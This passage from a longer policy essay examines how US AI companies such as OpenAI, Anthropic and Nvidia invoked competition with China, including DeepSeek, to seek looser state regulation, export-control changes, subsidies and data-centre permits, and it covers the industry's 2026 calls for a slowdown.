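Marx does not want Europe or Canada to build national champions that treat people the same way American companies do. In his talk, he complained that the EU often restrains American companies to make room for its own. In 2025, he regretted that governments had taken up digital sovereignty mainly as a defence issue.

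The plan's main weakness is cost. Marx admitted in the 2024 essay that countries would have to give up some economic returns for democratic control. They might manage this for social media or office software, but the most advanced AI needs far more computing power than most governments have. Open-weight models such as R1 would help, but a public body using one would still depend on a company in Hangzhou or California for the next version.

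### What DeepSeek meant for export controls

Marx regards the chip controls as an attempt to preserve American power. DeepSeek's success also raised the question of whether they work.

Many commentators took it as evidence that they don't. In a column published by interest.co.nz, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that DeepSeek had shown how clever software could at least partly make up for weaker hardware. Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) concluded that isolationism was a weak economic policy. The Internet Governance Project rejected the idea of a national race, arguing that the competitors are businesses and that most Americans have no reason to care whether the best model comes from Silicon Valley or Beijing. That argument is easier to accept for a chatbot than for AI with military uses.

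Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in his January 2025 essay. He thought V3's low cost continued an existing trend and did not show that export controls had failed. He argued that companies that learn to train models more cheaply spend the savings on better models, so the number of chips still matters. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to take millions of chips to build, and he wanted tighter controls to stop China from getting them. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, so the essay fits the pattern Marx describes, whether or not its argument is correct.

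Later evidence suggests that the export controls slowed DeepSeek but did not fully block its access to advanced chips. The H800 chips that trained V3 were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so the model did not test a complete ban. In material published with the *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip that the United States had restricted in 2022, and had used them in early experiments. High-Flyer had bought thousands of them before the restrictions. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior US official had accused DeepSeek of obtaining large numbers of the banned H100. Nvidia disputed this, and the official published no proof.

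There are clearer signs that DeepSeek was short of good chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. That December, DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2, a newer model, that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. This supports Amodei's view that chips still matter, though not necessarily his view that the United States should withhold them.

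American policy has since moved toward both looser and tighter export controls. Trump's administration angered national security experts by letting Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip that is still very useful for inference, to China, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In Congress, supporters of the MATCH Act want to ban exports of advanced chipmaking machines to all of China instead of to particular companies, according to Tech Policy Press. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that cheap Chinese models hardly matter as long as the United States controls the data centres, cloud services and undersea cables that AI relies on. Marx would agree that this infrastructure gives the United States power, which is why he wants other countries to stop depending on it.

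Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China helps the United States, because Chinese developers will then keep building on American technology. Amodei argues that American leadership depends on refusing to sell China those chips. Both appeal to the race with China, and both recommend policies that would help their own businesses.

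## Have companies won subsidies, looser rules and data centres by invoking China?

US technology companies have received much of what they asked for while warning about China, including faster permits for data centres and federal pressure on states not to regulate AI. It is harder to show that the warnings were the reason, because officials may have wanted the same things already, or acted to please voters or donors. The public record does show what companies requested, how they used China to justify it and what the government did next.

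### Looser rules

In early 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI policy. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March, about six weeks after the market fall. It argued that the government should support the American building plans because DeepSeek's success showed that the US lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Marx had taken the same success as a reason to doubt those plans. OpenAI also called DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled, without offering evidence.

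OpenAI's first request was for relief from state laws. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that they would help China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Under its plan, companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government would get protection from state rules on the security of the most powerful models. As an example of such a rule, it cited SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, that would have made developers test these models for safety before release.

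The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, but it also accepted that states could pass "prudent laws". That was less than OpenAI had asked for. A moratorium on state AI regulation would have gone further, but earlier that month the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip it from Trump's tax and spending bill, as Construction Dive reported.

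Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declaring that to win the race American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding them would take an act of Congress, and Trump told his advisers to draft one.

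So the companies and the government gave the same reason for the same policy. The claim that the companies persuaded the government is an inference, and the order of events is evidence against the simplest version of it. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, and three days later he made it US policy to enhance the country's "global dominance" in AI. OpenAI quoted that policy statement at the top of its submission, so it was partly repeating an aim Trump had already set. The White House received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Just Security found that those from companies, think tanks and other groups converged on energy, state laws and export controls.

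There is some evidence of influence. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called the administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Anthropic said that many of the AI Action Plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and the White House reprinted the remark in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The trade association for wholesale distributors made a similar claim there, which suggests that many groups could find their wishes in the plan.

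Personal ties may have mattered more than letters, since two of the officials who signed the plan had industry backgrounds and hardly needed submissions to learn what companies wanted. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was once a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and sells to the military. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and other technology companies, according to Transformer.

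OpenAI did worse on copyright. It wanted the government to defend companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted work under the doctrine of fair use. It argued that Chinese developers would use the material anyway, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Trump made a similar point in his speech launching the Action Plan. But the plan contains no recommendation on copyright, and his December order called for a national framework in which "copyrights are respected". Two federal judges did find in June 2025 that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, but they did not weigh competition with China.

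The record on antitrust, where Marx's argument began, is also mixed. In its Action Plan, the administration ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations to make sure none unduly burdened AI. OpenAI had not asked for this in its submission. Yet the same commission took Meta to trial in April 2025 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won that November, partly because the judge thought TikTok had become a serious competitor. Chinese competition therefore helped Meta avoid a breakup, but because of TikTok's place in the market rather than any threat China posed to the nation.

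### Advertising and election money

Companies have taken the same message to voters. During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

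That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). Transformer reported that the PAC had raised over $100 million and opposed policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May 2026, *Wired* reported that a related non-profit, Build American AI, was secretly funding messages that promoted AI and stoked fear of China. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, repeated the story in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026). The newspaper has its own reasons to present American worries about China as paid propaganda.

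This spending shows that the industry thinks the China argument works. Whether it does is less clear, since the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously after months of warnings about China.

### Subsidies

OpenAI announced Stargate as a private investment, although the first site had a local property-tax abatement. Two months later, in its March submission, the company asked the government for tax credits, loans, guarantees and commitments to buy computing power. It warned that without quick action, investors' money would "flow to projects backed and shaped by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

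In July 2025 Trump signed an order on data-centre permits that also told the Commerce Department to offer financial support to large projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. These measures overlap with OpenAI's requests too closely to dismiss, though they are also the usual tools of industrial policy, and the order alone doesn't show that any money was paid.

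The administration was less generous when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the government might "backstop" the financing of the company's chips. After an outcry, Sacks ruled out any federal bailout for AI, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

Other kinds of support have different histories, and it would be misleading to add them all up as winnings from the race.

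Companies also used China to argue for more defence contracts, though these are purchases rather than subsidies. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, gave similar warnings. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The department's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The link with industry is stronger here than in most cases because business figures on the commission were writing the government's own advice. But the military also had its own reasons to buy AI.

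Congress openly linked its subsidies for chip factories to China. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing, and companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. But the biggest grants went to manufacturers such as Intel, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, not to AI developers or social media companies. The government's stake in Intel grew out of the same programme. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the company in return for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants.

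Tax relief has the weakest link to arguments about China. The tax law of July 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. This greatly benefits companies buying chips for data centres, but it applies to farmers and furniture makers too. Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia has done so for well over a decade, mainly to attract investment that might otherwise go to another state. OpenAI tried to connect tax relief to China in October 2025, when it asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and the equipment that supplies them with power (OpenAI, 2025).

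The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the idea of an AI arms race, once used to keep regulators away, was now being used to justify state support for the industry. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, found in a June 2026 brief that the United States was pursuing an active industrial policy alongside deregulation. Both descriptions fit the record better than the idea that companies simply want the government to leave them alone.

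### Data centres

Companies' requests and government policy match most closely on permitting. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. OpenAI proposed exempting AI infrastructure from the full process, possibly through a national security waiver "given the global competition for AI leadership". The administration called for new exemptions of this kind for data centres in the Action Plan and the July order, and it also made federal land available for them. Time quoted Trump promising to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

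Again, the policy had begun before OpenAI's submission. In January 2025, a week before he left office, Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to offer sites for AI data centres. Companies could still have influenced the policy. In September 2024, Altman, Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other executives met White House officials to discuss power for AI, and the government announced a task force on data centres the same day. It is unclear how much fear of China added to the executives' case for jobs and investment.

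The comparison with China has the most substance on electricity. In its online summary of the Action Plan, the White House contrasted American energy capacity, which had "stagnated since the 1970s", with China's rapid growth. OpenAI made the same case in its October letter, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. OpenAI also thanked the Energy Department for moving the week before to connect large users to the grid faster. The president of the National Mining Association also welcomed the Action Plan, saying it acknowledged that coal plants were "essential to U.S. AI leadership".

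By 2026 companies and their allies were also invoking China to counter local opposition to data centres. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists that spring to call for cooperation on AI rules, the head of the American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to stop Americans building data centres. Foreign accounts may well spread messages against data centres, but Marx had covered similar local opposition in other countries in 2024. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) urged Americans to reject the use of China as an argument for the build-out. So far Washington has not taken decisions about data centres away from local communities, and Trump's December order told his advisers not to override state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting.

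### Research on the race narrative

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed study of how the industry has used China. It follows companies, investors and foundations from 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its evidence includes testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, contracts and the careers of officials. In Liu's account for Transformer, companies invoked China for very different purposes as their needs changed. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 submission and brought it into every proposal.

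Liu also compared the American story with Chinese policy. China's main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project, which a state racing to build AGI would probably do. Some Chinese executives do want to build AGI, but they have far less money. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

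This is strong evidence that companies used the argument and that many of them stood to gain, but it can't show what Congress or the White House would have done without it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, puts more weight on governments and commentators as the main promoters of the idea. Both accounts can be true if officials and executives reinforced each other, as Marx says they did. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the leading Republican and Democrat both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

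The study also found that companies want different things from the race. Anthropic supports export controls, but they have been costly for Nvidia, which wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after the government restricted sales of its H20 chip. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. Fear of China is therefore not only a tool of the industry, since it has produced a policy that much of the industry dislikes.

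Anthropic warns about China as loudly as anyone and has asked for far more power for data centres, but it opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and backed a California safety law in 2025. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

### Whether the competition is real

Two of OpenAI's claims show why a speaker's self-interest is a poor test of whether a claim is true. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. The claim about electricity in 2025 was also a sales pitch, but its figures were sound, and China was building capacity much faster. The figures somewhat overstate the gap, because much of China's new capacity was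 solar and wind, which run only part of the time.

Many people without AI products to sell think the competition matters. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese diplomats are using international talks on AI rules to weaken the American position. The Austrian institute oiip points out that armed forces already use AI for targeting and logistics, so the military stakes do not depend on AGI. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race, though one observer it quoted worked for Wedbush Securities, an investment firm.

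Many critics of the race narrative accept part of this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that the competition and the risks are real. He disputes the belief that one country will cross a finish line and gain a permanent advantage, which makes any delay look fatal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers compete on other things, such as efficiency and adoption. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as mainly between American companies. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and thinks neither is under much control.

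Chinese progress in AI is a good reason to protect model weights from theft or to worry about autonomous weapons, but a much weaker reason to let a company train on novels without paying or to stop Colorado from regulating hiring software.

Critics also worry that the arms race story could become self-fulfilling. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge University project warn that the language of an arms race narrows the choices politicians think they have. Liu gives the example of a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, who complained that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. But Liu and Widder (2026) later noted in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to continue talks on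 AI in Shenzhen that November.

### The calls for limits in 2026

In 2026 some of the executives who had warned most about China began asking for limits on their own companies. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only once adequate safeguards are in place.

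This doesn't easily fit the idea that companies invoke China simply to avoid regulation. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford compliance teams that a start-up can't, but Amodei's proposals would also slow Anthropic's most valuable work. Sacks had himself invoked China in January 2025, when he cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump was right to scrap Biden's AI rules.

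The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would not join in. Euronews raised it in July 2026 in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, as Western companies and governments debated a slowdown. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that an American push to get there first could provoke it to start. They warn that the United States might lose such a race, that the race might lead to war, or that both countries might lose control of the AI. They want the US government to improve safety on its own as well as by agreement.

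Not every executive has changed course. In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still calling for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Brockman has argued both sides. He put his name to OpenAI's proposal for limits a little over a year after helping to launch a super PAC that warns against letting China get ahead.
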